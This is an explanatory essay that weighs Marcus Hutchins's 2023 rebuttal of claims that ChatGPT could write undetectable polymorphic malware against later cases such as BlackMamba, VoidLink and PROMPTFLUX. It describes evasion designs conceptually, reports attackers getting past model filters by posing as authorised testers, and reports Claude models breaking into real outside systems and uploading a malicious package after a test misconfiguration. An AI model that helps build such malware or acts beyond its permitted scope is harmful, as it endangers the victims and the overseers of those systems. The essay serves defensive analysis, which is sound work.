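# Marcus Hutchins on the 2023 claims that ChatGPT could write dangerous malware

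## The claims of early 2023 and who disputed them

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write prose and computer code, on 30 November 2022. Two security companies, CyberArk in January 2023 and HYAS in March, published demonstrations in which an OpenAI model wrote the harmful part of a malicious program while the program was already running. Both companies wrote that security products would find such software very hard to catch, and news sites repeated the claim, sometimes in stronger words. Marcus Hutchins, a British malware analyst who writes under the name MalwareTech, answered CyberArk in February with an essay, *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, in which he called the company's claims "either misleading or false".

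### Malware and how security software finds it

Malware is software written to harm a computer's owner. Ransomware, for example, locks the owner's files and demands payment for the key. A keylogger records what the owner types, including passwords and card numbers. Much malware stays in contact with a command-and-control server, a computer the attacker uses to send it orders or more code.

The older way to find malware is signature-based detection. A security company records something distinctive about a malicious file, and its product then blocks any file that matches. Eran Shimony, one of the two CyberArk researchers, said in *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of CyberArk's podcast, that a signature can be a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the functions its code uses, or other traits. The method's weakness is that an attacker who changes the code may also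 change the signature.

Polymorphic malware exploits this weakness by changing its code from copy to copy, or from run to run, while its function stays the same. Hutchins explained the trick with the number 2. A program can store a 2 directly, store a 1 and add 1, start from zero and add 1 twice, or store a 3 and subtract 1. Each set of instructions gives the same result. A whole program offers so many of these choices that no two copies need look alike, and a company that relied on signatures alone would have to keep writing new ones.

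Behavioural detection avoids the problem by ignoring how the code looks and watching what the program does when it runs, including which files it opens, which other programs it interferes with and where it sends data. Ransomware has to encrypt files no matter how its encryption code is written. Some products also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage, to observe it. Large organisations usually buy this kind of protection as EDR (endpoint detection and response), which monitors every computer in the organisation and flags or blocks anything that looks malicious.

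### The two demonstrations

Shimony and Tsarfati (2023) published *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* on 17 January on the research blog of CyberArk, a company that sells identity security, meaning control over who may log in to what. Malware authors can test their work in private for as long as they like, but once it is on the victim's computer, security software can detect its plainly malicious code. The two researchers proposed leaving that code out. The program that reaches the victim would contain little more than a Python interpreter and the means to contact OpenAI's model and the attacker's command-and-control server.

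Their example was file encryption. The server orders the program to encrypt a file, and the program requests a suitable function from the model, which returns it as text. Code from a chatbot often fails, so the program tests the function on a dummy file with known contents and sends the result to the server, which tries to decrypt it. If that works, the server approves the function and the interpreter runs the text as code on the real files. If it fails, the program requests another version and repeats the test. In this method, called run-time generation, the malicious part does not exist on the victim's computer until a language model supplies it, and it can be different every time.

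On the podcast, Shimony made the best case for taking this seriously. Until then, he argued, attackers had pasted snippets from ChatGPT into malware they were writing anyway and sent out the finished product. CyberArk's program, once inside the victim's network, kept fetching new code from OpenAI, and that traffic did not look malicious. He said the prototype could already record keystrokes, encrypt files, survive a restart and insert code into other running programs, and that further modules were easy to think of. He thought it better for defenders to build such a program before criminals did, so that security vendors would have time to prepare. To detect it, he suggested looking at which processes contact OpenAI's servers, since an employee opening ChatGPT in a browser is normal but any other process on an office computer doing so ought to "raise a red flag".

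The post makes a broad claim and a narrower one. In their opening summary, Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that the malware's capabilities "can easily evade security products" with "very little effort or investment by the adversary". Later, when explaining why the design should work, they called it highly evasive to "security products that rely on signature-based detection" and added that it would get past a Windows feature that lets antivirus software inspect scripts. That is a much smaller set of defences than "security products", although they also used the general phrase "difficult to detect" elsewhere in the body. They did not name any product they had tried it on. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*, which quotes further comments from Shimony, reports that the malware evaded most of the products CyberArk tested, but does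 not name them either.

Shimony told the podcast that the work described as taking very little effort took several weeks, though not full-time. The team itself had written a skeleton for the program and the logic for checking the model's code and communicating with the server. He has a background in writing and dissecting malware and, by his own count, is credited with finding around 100 publicly registered software vulnerabilities. He may well be right that a criminal organisation or a state would do more in less time, but that prediction doesn't cover beginners.

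CyberArk presented a later version, called ChattyCaty, at the Hack in the Box security conference on 21 April 2023. Shimony and Tsarfati's slides, *ChatGPT*, show three parts: the malware, a validator and the command-and-control server. The abstract, HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), describes modules that come from ChatGPT and are loaded and run after they pass a test in an isolated environment. According to the abstract, polymorphic malware had been costly to develop and difficult to extend with new functions on the fly, and ChatGPT removes both obstacles. In a February 2025 podcast episode, CyberArk (2025) still introduced Shimony's team as the first research group to make polymorphic malware with ChatGPT.

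HYAS, a threat-intelligence company, went further with a keylogger it named BlackMamba. HYAS (2023) released it on 7 March as a proof of concept, a demonstration of what is possible, with no real victim. eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection* quotes at length from a blog post in which Jeff Sims, HYAS's principal security engineer, described the mechanism. The victim runs a program that contains nothing harmful. The program contacts OpenAI's service, receives the code for a keylogger, and executes that code in memory without saving it to disk. The next time it runs, it gets a newly written keylogger. The keylogger sends what the victim types through Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat application, to a channel the attacker controls.

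Unlike CyberArk's design, BlackMamba has no command-and-control server, either to deliver the malicious code or to check it. Sims emphasised this. Security products look for traffic between an infected computer and an attacker's server, but BlackMamba's two connections, to OpenAI and Teams, both lead to reputable companies. Many organisations use Teams all day, over encrypted channels, so stolen data is hard to pick out from ordinary messages. The malicious code is also new at each run and stays in memory. From these features, HYAS concluded that BlackMamba belonged to a "new breed of malware" and was "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions".

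The case is stronger for the combination of techniques than for any one of them. HYAS's *BlackMamba Research Whitepaper* is fairly open about this, describing attackers who combine "typically well-detected behaviors in unusual ways". Saying that BlackMamba does without an attacker's infrastructure is also a little generous, since OpenAI's service delivers the code and the Teams channel collects what the keylogger steals. Using these two services instead of running a server may be harder to notice, but it still leaves traffic that a defender can examine.

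Both companies called their programs polymorphic, and part of the dispute is about that word. Shimony uses it to mean the same algorithm written in different instructions, whatever produces them. Hutchins reserves it for malware that rewrites itself, and objected that a program that depends on an outside service for new code does not do this. The label matters little, because whether the changed code helps the malware escape detection does not depend on what changed it.

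### From the companies' posts to the headlines

Some of the coverage was careful. ITPro said near the top of its article that the method defeated signature-based products, and Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Could Create Polymorphic Malware Wave, Researchers Warn* (2023) kept the claim conditional. Other outlets went further than the companies had. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Good at Writing Malware, It Turns Out* promised malware "that will destroy your computer" in its subheading, and concluded that ChatGPT could make hacking far easier for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who use other people's tools. CyberArk's post did say that everyone could now ask the chatbot for simple encryption code, but it described a program built by two professionals and did not test what a beginner could do.

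Headlines also generalized from the BlackMamba test. HYAS had tried it on a single EDR product, which it did not name. The next day, Dark Reading ran the story as *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), a headline that extended the result from one product to modern EDR security as a whole. Tom's Hardware covered both demonstrations under a still broader headline, *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques*. By April, the security company Forcepoint had a demonstration of its own, and Fox News (2023) reported that AI-created malware was sending "shockwaves" through the cybersecurity world.

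Some of these claims came from the security companies themselves, not from headline writers. HYAS wrote "virtually undetectable", and CyberArk wrote "easily evade security products" in its own summary, which several outlets copied.

Some people with no product to sell also took the worry seriously. In January, the security expert Bruce Schneier commented on code that the company Check Point had collected from criminal forums, in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023). He thought the code was not very good, "but it's a start", and his concern was that it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

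Other people in the industry were irritated. *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity*, a post on the blog of the security company Field Effect, criticised the Dark Reading story by name, along with the constant rediscovery of supposedly game-changing techniques that were decades old. Kevin Henson, a malware analyst at IBM, said the concepts in BlackMamba "are not new", since defenders had already seen malware that hid in memory and changed its code. In June 2024 CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, still found opinion split between people who feared sophisticated new threats and those who thought generative AI merely automated the assembly of malicious code already on the internet.

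### Marcus Hutchins and his essay

Hutchins has both written malware and worked to stop it. As a teenager he got involved in cybercrime forums and became a criminal group's professional malware developer, he told SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*. His job included maintaining the code that got the group's software past antivirus products, which is close to the skill that CyberArk and HYAS credited to a chatbot. When he discussed his own trials of ChatGPT with the news site CyberScoop, he said he had a decade of this experience.

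He left that work for a legitimate job, and in May 2017 became famous for stopping WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. While analysing its code, he noticed a web address that nobody had registered. He bought the address for $10.69 to monitor the outbreak, and found that WannaCry stopped spreading wherever it could reach a working site there. Three months later the FBI arrested him over his earlier malware. He pleaded guilty to two charges, and the judge, who seems to have accepted that he had already reformed, let him go with a year under supervision.

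Hutchins is now Principal Threat Researcher at Expel, which sells attack detection and response as a service. So he too works for a company with a commercial interest, since Expel gains if customers believe that good monitoring still works. *AI malware* (Finch, 2026), a page on Expel's site, gives the transcript of an interview in which Hutchins argues much as he did in 2023, and it ends with an invitation to schedule a product demonstration. But he wrote his essay replying to CyberArk well before he took the job. He was 22 when he stopped WannaCry and 32 when SecurityWeek profiled him, about a year after Expel recruited him.

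Hutchins's essay appeared in February 2023, a month before BlackMamba, and its target is CyberArk. He doesn't name BlackMamba in any known post or video from 2023. In the 2026 interview he rejected "AI polymorphic malware" as a category, again without mentioning BlackMamba or HYAS. Many of his arguments seem to apply to BlackMamba, but he is not known to have judged that program specifically.

Hutchins also wrote that, for phishing emails, ChatGPT added little to free translation tools and templates anyone could copy. He disagreed with the companies and the press about malware on three points. One is novice uplift, the added ability a model gives to someone who could not do the task alone. Hutchins thought ChatGPT was bad at anything beyond short snippets, and that a person who cannot program would not know why the code failed to run. He added that anyone that unskilled could find finished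 malware through a search engine.

Hutchins disagreed with CyberArk most directly about evasion. He thought security products had long since stopped depending on signatures, so rewriting the code gained an attacker very little. Criminals could already pay a crypting service to disguise their malware and get a better result than ChatGPT could give them.

Check Point and others had cited posts on hacking forums as evidence that criminals had taken up the technology. Hutchins considered this evidence circular because the security industry had spent months advertising ChatGPT as a hacking tool, and people on the forums were now talking about what they had heard. The posts he had seen came from sellers of access to ChatGPT, programmers who wanted attention, and beginners asking why their code did not work.

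## Can a chatbot let a novice write working malware?

Writing as MalwareTech in February 2023, Hutchins accepted that ChatGPT could write malicious code. He said it could produce a short script that loads a web page, and probably one that encrypts files. But working malware consists of many such parts, and when he tried to combine them, the chatbot lost track of the task. Each added requirement made this worse. It could take in only a limited amount of text, too little for a whole program, and it answered the same request differently each time, which made the pieces hard to debug and even harder to join.

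Somebody therefore has to repair and assemble the code, and Hutchins thought this took knowledge that a novice lacks. He considered writing code the last stage of programming, after working out what the program should do and the limits of its design. He compared the chatbot to a higher-level programming language such as Python, whose programmers don't write machine instructions but still have to understand the program.

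His example was a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies are small records that can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies them may be able to get into the account. ChatGPT's code left a placeholder where a real value belonged, looked for the cookies in the wrong place on Hutchins's computer, and misread the format in which Chrome stores them. It also did not account for Chrome's encryption and had no way to send anything to the thief. Hutchins spotted all of this by reading the code, which a novice could not have done.

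He had a little more luck with ransomware. In CyberScoop's *Reality check*, he said that even with his background he had needed three hours to get one functional piece of code, and that was in Python, a comparatively easy language. ChatGPT gave him a routine for encrypting files, but when he tried to add the other features ransomware needs, it made beginner's mistakes, such as putting steps in the wrong order.

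Hutchins's last argument is that novices can already find finished malware by searching online, which does not depend on how well the chatbot writes code. He pointed out that ChatGPT learned to code from public examples and that hacking forums also have developers for hire. The headlines described a threat that required a novice with enough skill to design malware but not enough to find it on Google. If Hutchins is right, even a model that wrote perfect code would help a novice only to the extent that its malware was better than what the novice could already download or buy.

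### What the demonstrators already knew

Check Point had published an apparent counterexample two months before the essay. In *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) built a complete attack under the rule that they would write no code themselves. It consisted of a phishing email, an Excel document with a malicious macro (a small program inside the document), and a program that gives the attacker control of the victim's computer. ChatGPT wrote the email and the macro. OpenAI's Codex, a model that turns English into code, wrote the rest. The researchers said they "only put together the pieces of the puzzle".

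Check Point's researchers contributed substantially to the result. They chose the sequence of attack, judged ChatGPT's first macro naive and pressed it for a better one. They asked for a check on whether the program was running in a sandbox. They also realised that a victim's computer might not be able to run Python, and asked Codex for a remedy. A beginner would not have known that any of these problems existed. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point acknowledged the need for such knowledge to CyberScoop, saying that an attacker "has to know what exactly he wants" and that a bare request for malware produces nothing useful. Hutchins complained to the same site that programmers who show off ChatGPT's coding are "not realizing how much they're contributing".

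Forcepoint's April 2023 demonstration was more plausibly the work of a novice, because Aaron Mulgrew, who built it, described himself as a "novice" in malware development, according to TechSpot. His program searched a computer for documents, hid them inside image files and uploaded the images to Google Drive. In *ChatGPT and its impact on cybersecurity*, Mulgrew says that he wrote none of the code and found it "surprisingly easy" to combine the snippets, the step at which Hutchins had failed. He then uploaded the result to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of security products. Five of 69 flagged it, and he had ChatGPT revise the code until none did. SoS-VO's *Researcher Tricks ChatGPT Into Building Undetectable Steganography Malware*, which summarises a Dark Reading story, says the whole job took about four hours. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just created malware, and that's seriously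 scary* compared the program to the work of nation-states and concluded that people with little coding experience could easily do the same.

Although Mulgrew was a novice at malware, he was a solutions architect at a security company and not new to computing. He chose the hiding technique himself. He picked Google Drive because company networks usually trust Google, saw that his first version could handle only small documents, and had a theory about what in the file had alerted the five products. TechSpot adds that he chose the programming language Go partly because he could debug it by hand if he had to. His experiment suggests that in 2023 someone with a good general knowledge of IT, but none of malware, could get a working prototype in an afternoon. ChatGPT therefore gave real help, more than Hutchins allowed for, but to a much smaller group than the "script kiddies" of the headlines.

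Jeff Sims also describes trial and error in building BlackMamba, and he was a professional who could tell a good result from a bad one. None of these companies gave the task to a beginner.

Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation* comes closest to a measurement from that year. It tested GPT-3.5, then the easiest version to use for free. The researchers requested a snippet of code for each technique they tested from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every snippet needed some change before it would run properly, sometimes only filling in an address. After those changes, about 42% did everything requested, 10% did part of it and 48% failed. The model did best at code that gathers information about a computer, where 77% succeeded, and worst at code for evading defences, where 20% did. Trend Micro concluded that full automation was still out of reach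 and that the model mainly helped people who already understood how to make malware. This is close to Hutchins's position on the models of 2023.

### Hutchins's trials at three levels of skill

Hutchins described later trials in the April 2026 interview that Finch published for Expel. He had worked with AI models both as an expert and while pretending to know nothing about malware and little about coding. When he posed as a beginner, he mostly got malware that did not work.

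Hutchins described a different problem for people who can code a little and know something about malware. They got programs that ran, but a language model tends to produce the most common answer in its training data, and the most common way of doing something malicious is also the one that security products detect best. He expected antivirus software to catch such malware. As an expert, he could use the models for the dull parts of the work and finish a little sooner, but he learned no new techniques from them and could have done all of it without them.

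The result for beginners is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with more than 15 years of experience has to guess what a beginner would type and when they would give up. A real beginner can paste each error message back into the chat for weeks. Hutchins also did not say which models he used or how many attempts he made, and by 2026 those details matter a great deal. Expel's write-up of the interview summarises the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can carry out attacks but the best attacks are no better. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that low-skilled attackers get malware that doesn't work, since a lower floor implies that some of them must be getting something that works.

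### What the models did and what the people knew

A case from the year before contradicts him more directly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who used its model Claude to develop ransomware and had sold it on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged from $400 for the ransomware alone to $1,200 for a tool that disguises programs. Claude supplied the encryption, the low-level Windows work and the methods of avoiding analysis. The seller knew how to run a shop on the dark web, decided which features to ask for, and kept steering Claude from a basic version to a more elaborate one. According to Anthropic, the seller appeared unable to implement or debug the complex parts without AI.

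Anthropic only inferred the seller's lack of skill from how the person used Claude. It names no victims, so it's unclear how well the ransomware worked for anyone who bought it, but Anthropic could see how it was developed and judged it capable. If Anthropic was right about the seller, then by 2025 someone who couldn't fix malware code could still get working malware by having the model fix it. The case also complicates Hutchins's argument that a novice can simply buy malware, because this apparent novice was selling it.

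In the same report, Anthropic describes North Korean workers who were hired under false identities by technology companies abroad and did not seem able to write or debug code without Claude. They still passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers. Hutchins's 2023 argument was that someone who doesn't understand code cannot use a chatbot to produce complex software of any kind, including malware. These workers seem to have produced at least ordinary software, though most of it was routine web development, which is far from malware.

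Experienced developers gained much more. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) examines a large malware framework for Linux, the operating system that runs most cloud servers. Check Point Research first credited the framework to several developers with "a high level of technical expertise" in multiple programming languages. It then found planning documents and source code that the developer had left exposed on a server, which indicated that one person had written it with TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant built into a code editor. The project probably began in late November 2025. By 4 December the framework worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code, although the plan called for 30 weeks of work by three teams.

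The developer supplied a file with the initial design, a small existing codebase and a set of requirements. The AI turned these into an architecture, a schedule and detailed coding rules, and then wrote nearly all of the code in stages. Check Point Research believes the developer still had to test the code, join the parts and refine the specifications. When its researchers gave the same documents to a model, one stage at a time, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's.

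VoidLink refutes the technical half of Hutchins's 2023 argument, since a model that can write 88,000 working lines in a week can assemble components. But it supports his view that skill matters. In a later review, Check Point Research (2026) used VoidLink as its standard for AI-built malware and described the more capable criminals as those who combine expertise in the field with disciplined use of AI. The replication is less reassuring, because a good specification contains much of the expert's knowledge. A less skilled person who obtained one might need less knowledge of their own, though nobody has shown a beginner doing this.

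The most awkward case for Hutchins involves an amateur in Addis Ababa. In June 2026 the malware researchers at OALABS published full logs of this person's sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to the flyingpenguin security blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, the amateur used them to break into at least fourteen companies. The instructions were sometimes only a couple of words long, and the models did the technical work on an ordinary consumer subscription. If this account is accurate, the amateur's contribution was to choose targets, persist and falsely claim to be an authorised tester.

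The blog discusses the logs to criticise Hutchins, who had left them out of an essay that September. Its brief account does not specify whether the amateur needed any custom malware. That limits what the case proves about writing malware, but the case also exposes a gap in the argument that novices can find malware on Google. A novice who downloads a program still has to work out which company is vulnerable and what to do after getting in. Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised this possibility in 2023, when he told CyberScoop that ChatGPT might guide people through an intrusion with existing tools and no new malware. On this evidence, a novice in 2026 may gain more from a model that runs the attack than from one that writes the malware.

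### Whether better filters keep novices out

Hutchins agreed in 2023 that models would become more capable. But he expected the filters that block malicious requests to improve too, until bypassing them would take skill "far past the level" of the unskilled hackers people were worried about. Getting past ChatGPT's filter already took him so long that he could usually find the same code faster on Google.

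Trend Micro found that malicious code was extremely easy to get from ChatGPT at launch and that OpenAI improved its filters within the year, although Trend Micro's researchers could still get around them. AI companies also started to look at who was using their models. Anthropic automatically banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean malware group before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned its other two. After finding the ransomware seller, Anthropic banned the account and added new ways to detect people generating or modifying malware.

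But the seller had been in business since at least January, and the amateur carried out fourteen break-ins. In the Expel interview that Finch published, Hutchins's colleague Aaron Walton described an attacker who used Claude against Mexican government bodies after telling it the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report security flaws. Legitimate testers make many of the same requests as criminals, and a model can do little to check who is asking. Hutchins assumed in his forecast that filters would hinder the least skilled most, but they may not, because lying about one's job takes no programming skill.

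The strictest barrier has been to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to only about forty approved organisations, by flyingpenguin's count. In April 2026 Hutchins said that it would be "extremely irresponsible" for a leading company to build a model that can hack at a very sophisticated level and release it to the public. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards don't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Flyingpenguin reports that the security company AISLE tried eight open-weight models on the software flaw used to showcase Mythos, and all eight found it. Finding one known flaw is much easier than running an attack, but the result suggests that restricting the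 best models delays misuse for a limited time.

### Whether language models will "cap out"

Hutchins also told Expel that language models only simulate reasoning and will "cap out" before they can replace a human operator. An expert can build a system around them that automates much of an attack, but someone has to design that system. He thought Mythos was an example. He rated the threat from AI malware at three out of ten for the models of April 2026, and perhaps five for anything released in the next two years. Walton gave it a six.

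In September he found support for this view in a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview fully took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no security software or human defenders. Hutchins estimated that each full success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. He thought that a 70% failure rate against an undefended network should have made people much less excited.

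It is a fair warning against assuming that the model would do as well against a defended company, but it is poor evidence of a ceiling on ability. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and its results were still improving at the largest budget the institute allowed, as MalwareTech acknowledges. In early 2023, the model Hutchins tried could not reliably join two parts of one program. Flyingpenguin also objects to the price comparison, because criminals could not buy Mythos Preview at any price and the cheaper models they can get are the ones that matter.

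By December 2026 the strongest public models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can easily write and assemble ordinary malware when their safeguards do not stop them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The incidents are weak evidence of what a novice could do, because the testers had set the models a hacking task, but no human operator guided the models into those particular systems. Hutchins wrote that same month that he still saw mostly "AI slop" from real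 attackers, and promised to be the first to raise the alarm if that changed.

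## Does malware rewritten by a chatbot escape security software?

Hutchins's example of four ways to get the number 2 illustrates most of his argument about evasion. A signature based on a copy of the malware that stores the 2 directly will miss a copy that stores a 3 and subtracts 1. But both copies then use the 2 in the same way. If it is the number of seconds the program waits before encrypting the owner's files, both copies wait two seconds and start encrypting, so a product that watches for mass encryption will catch both or neither.

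A chatbot can change more than single instructions, though. Shimony and Tsarfati had ChatGPT rewrite a program that inserts code into another running program, and the new version called different Windows functions to do it. They thought such changes would make malware harder for security products to detect. A product that looks only for the usual function could miss the new version. But the program still has to insert the code, so a product that watches for the insertion itself should catch every version.

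Field Effect, the security company that had complained about the BlackMamba headlines, made the same point about keyloggers. There are a limited number of ways to record keystrokes, and once a product can recognise one of them in use, rewriting the code does not hide it. A model would have to switch to a method that the product cannot recognise. In Hutchins's later trials, the models tended to use the most common methods instead.

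### The five objections to CyberArk's design

The MalwareTech essay lists five objections of varying strength to CyberArk's proposal. The one that has weakened most since then is that ChatGPT could not write working code. Hutchins said that even the sample code in CyberArk's post didn't work, and a caption in the post describes one sample as "not fully complete". CyberArk had partly answered this objection by having the program test each function before using it, so that after a bad answer it could simply send another request. The test suits encryption, because the attacker's server can check the result by decrypting it. It is harder to see how a program could quietly test other code, such as code that lets it survive a restart. Each test also runs on the victim's computer and sends data to the attacker, which gives security software more to detect. But the models of 2026 write much better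 code, so fewer tests would fail.

Hutchins also objected to the use of Python. Windows cannot run Python without extra software, so an attacker usually packs the code and an interpreter into one program. He argued that this puts a standard loader around the code, which makes it pointless to have a chatbot rewrite what is inside. Encrypting the contents with a new key each time would work better. This is a good objection to having a chatbot rewrite a finished Python program, but it does not really apply to run-time generation, in which the new code arrives after the packed program has started.

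Hutchins's complaint that the design was convoluted and had several points of failure is stronger, because the malware gets new code only as long as OpenAI answers its requests. He thought ChatGPT might notice the malicious requests and block them. This was less of an obstacle in early 2023 than he implied, since Shimony and Tsarfati had found that OpenAI did not seem to filter requests sent by a program. But a model's provider can also close the attacker's account, which cuts off every copy of the malware that relies on it.

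Hutchins added that crypting services already did the job far better. CyberArk's post does not compare its program with one, so it gives an attacker who already pays for such a service no reason to switch. His remaining objection, that modern products do not depend on signatures, matters most, but it needs more qualification than he gave it.

### Whether security products still use signatures

Hutchins wrote that security products now combine behavioural detection, sandboxing and emulation (running code on a simulated computer), and that polymorphism defeats none of these. Field Effect agrees that rewriting malware does not hide what it does, but still considers signatures "quite valuable". Checking a file against known patterns is quick, and an exact match leaves almost no doubt. A well-written pattern can also recognise related programs whose files are not identical. Behavioural detection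 can use more of the computer's resources, and it has to distinguish malware from legitimate software that does some of the same things. An attacker who gets past the signatures has therefore evaded an efficient and useful layer of defence, even if others remain.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how well a language model could help malware evade that layer. It had a model rewrite malicious JavaScript in small steps, such as renaming variables and adding code that does nothing. After each step, a separate tool confirmed that the program still behaved the same way. The rewritten code evaded a static classifier, which analyzes code without running it, and far fewer VirusTotal scanners flagged it.

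*Polymorphic Python Malware* (Mertens, 2025) describes a Python program that controls a victim's computer remotely and has built-in functions for changing its own code. Only 2 of 64 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. Hutchins had called polymorphism "pretty much obsolete" and said that malware authors rarely used Python, so the program is some evidence against both claims. The result does not prove that the program would have escaped a full EDR product, because a VirusTotal score mostly reflects scans of the file, not how the program behaves when it runs on an office computer.

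An intrusion in June 2026 suggests that attackers can get past signatures with a simpler method than CyberArk's. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the security company Huntress recovered a script that had mapped the users and computers on a victim's network. The script still contained a placeholder where the server's name belonged, and its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which Huntress took as signs that a model had written it. Nobody had a signature for the script because it was new, and it didn't need to contact a model during the attack. The intruder otherwise used familiar methods, getting in with a stolen password and taking the data out with ordinary cloud tools. SC Media advised defenders to watch for malicious actions instead of known files.

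### The BlackMamba test and its critics

HYAS claimed more than CyberArk did, and it also cited a test. In the post quoted by eSecurity Planet, Jeff Sims called the keylogger "truly polymorphic", which it would not be by Hutchins's definition. His definition is narrower than others used in the industry. Mertens defines polymorphic malware by its changing appearance, regardless of what causes the changes. Field Effect accepted that BlackMamba was polymorphic but rejected nearly everything HYAS concluded from it.

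Hutchins's distinction is still useful for detecting BlackMamba. Malware that carries its own rewriting engine can change without outside help, but BlackMamba has to contact OpenAI each time it runs, and the program that makes the request stays the same. Defenders can look for that program and for the connection, however often the keylogger changes.

HYAS ran BlackMamba many times against one EDR product, which it described only as industry-leading, and got no alerts. Field Effect listed what a reader would need to know before drawing any conclusion from this:

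- Was a debugger, a tool for examining running programs, active on the test computer? Some products switch off features when they find one.
- Was the product a trial version, and were all its features switched on? Vendors suspect malware authors of testing against trial versions, and some charge extra for full protection.
- Were its detection rules up to date?
- Was anybody looking at the data it sent to a central server? An EDR product may record something suspicious for an analyst without raising an alert on the computer itself.
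- Had the tester approved the program as an administrator? A product may trust something that the user appears to have started on purpose.
- How did the product react to the original, hand-written keylogger?

The last question matters most because if the product also missed the hand-written keylogger, the model contributed nothing to the evasion. If it caught that keylogger but missed BlackMamba, something in HYAS's design worked, although it would take further tests to tell whether that was the constant rewriting or keeping the code off the disk. Field Effect suspected that the product did not recognise this way of logging keystrokes, but admitted that it had no evidence.

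Field Effect also overstated its case, but in the other direction. It wrote that even the most basic EDR products would detect or block several parts of BlackMamba in a real attack, including the unusual traffic to ChatGPT and the installation of the keylogger. HYAS had just reported a product that raised no alerts. The test conditions may explain the difference, but Field Effect cited its long experience as evidence and cited no test of its own.

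SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* argues that each part of the design was old. Attackers had already hidden their traffic in services such as Dropbox and Microsoft Azure, and had long kept malicious code in memory to avoid products that watch the disk. SentinelOne said that its own product and several others could see what such code does. This is a fair answer to HYAS's claim of a new breed of malware, but a weaker one to its claim about the combination of these parts, because a product might recognise each part separately and still miss them together.

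SentinelOne did run a demonstration, nine days after HYAS released BlackMamba. In the video, SentinelOne (2023) had ChatGPT write a keylogger that also deleted Windows's backup copies of files. An employee copied the code into a script by hand and packed it into a program, which SentinelOne's product stopped when it started. This was a much easier test than BlackMamba because the malicious code was already in the file, rather than arriving later and staying in memory. Deleting backups is also typical of ransomware and may have triggered the detection. Like Field Effect, SentinelOne sells the kind of product that HYAS said it had evaded, and neither company established whether HYAS had evaded the one it tried.

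### Run-time generation in real malware

Malware that queries a language model while it runs had reached real victims by the summer of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, as the first such program Google had seen in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, whose computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July. While posing as an image generator, the program prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, a model available through Hugging Face, for Windows commands that would collect details of the computer and copy the victim's documents into one folder. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

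The model supplied a few commands that APT28 could easily have written into the program. Leaving them out may have made the file look less suspicious, but collecting a victim's documents is the same activity whether the model or APT28 writes the commands. Later samples had additional disguises and a new way of communicating with the attackers, which suggests that APT28 did not rely on the model to keep the program hidden.

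PROMPTFLUX came closer to the self-rewriting malware described in the headlines. Google found it in June 2025 and considered it experimental. It was designed to use Gemini, Google's model, to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and to save the result where Windows would start it automatically. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the author had disabled the self-updating function, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX in that state could not compromise a network or a device. Google then shut down the accounts and other assets behind it, exploiting a weakness that Hutchins had pointed to in 2023. Each hourly rewrite also had to keep the key to the Gemini account and the instructions for the next rewrite, so some contents would have stayed the same from copy to copy even if all the code changed.

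PromptLock, which had a model write scripts to search, steal and encrypt files, was a research project at New York University, though it first looked like the arrival of AI ransomware. Google lists it as a proof of concept. HONESTCUE most closely resembles BlackMamba. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* explains that it gets code from Gemini that downloads further malware and runs it in memory, leaving little on the disk. Google's researchers had not linked it to any attack and thought that one person or a small group was trying out the idea. Gemini supplies only the code that fetches the final malware, so the attacker still has to write or buy that malware.

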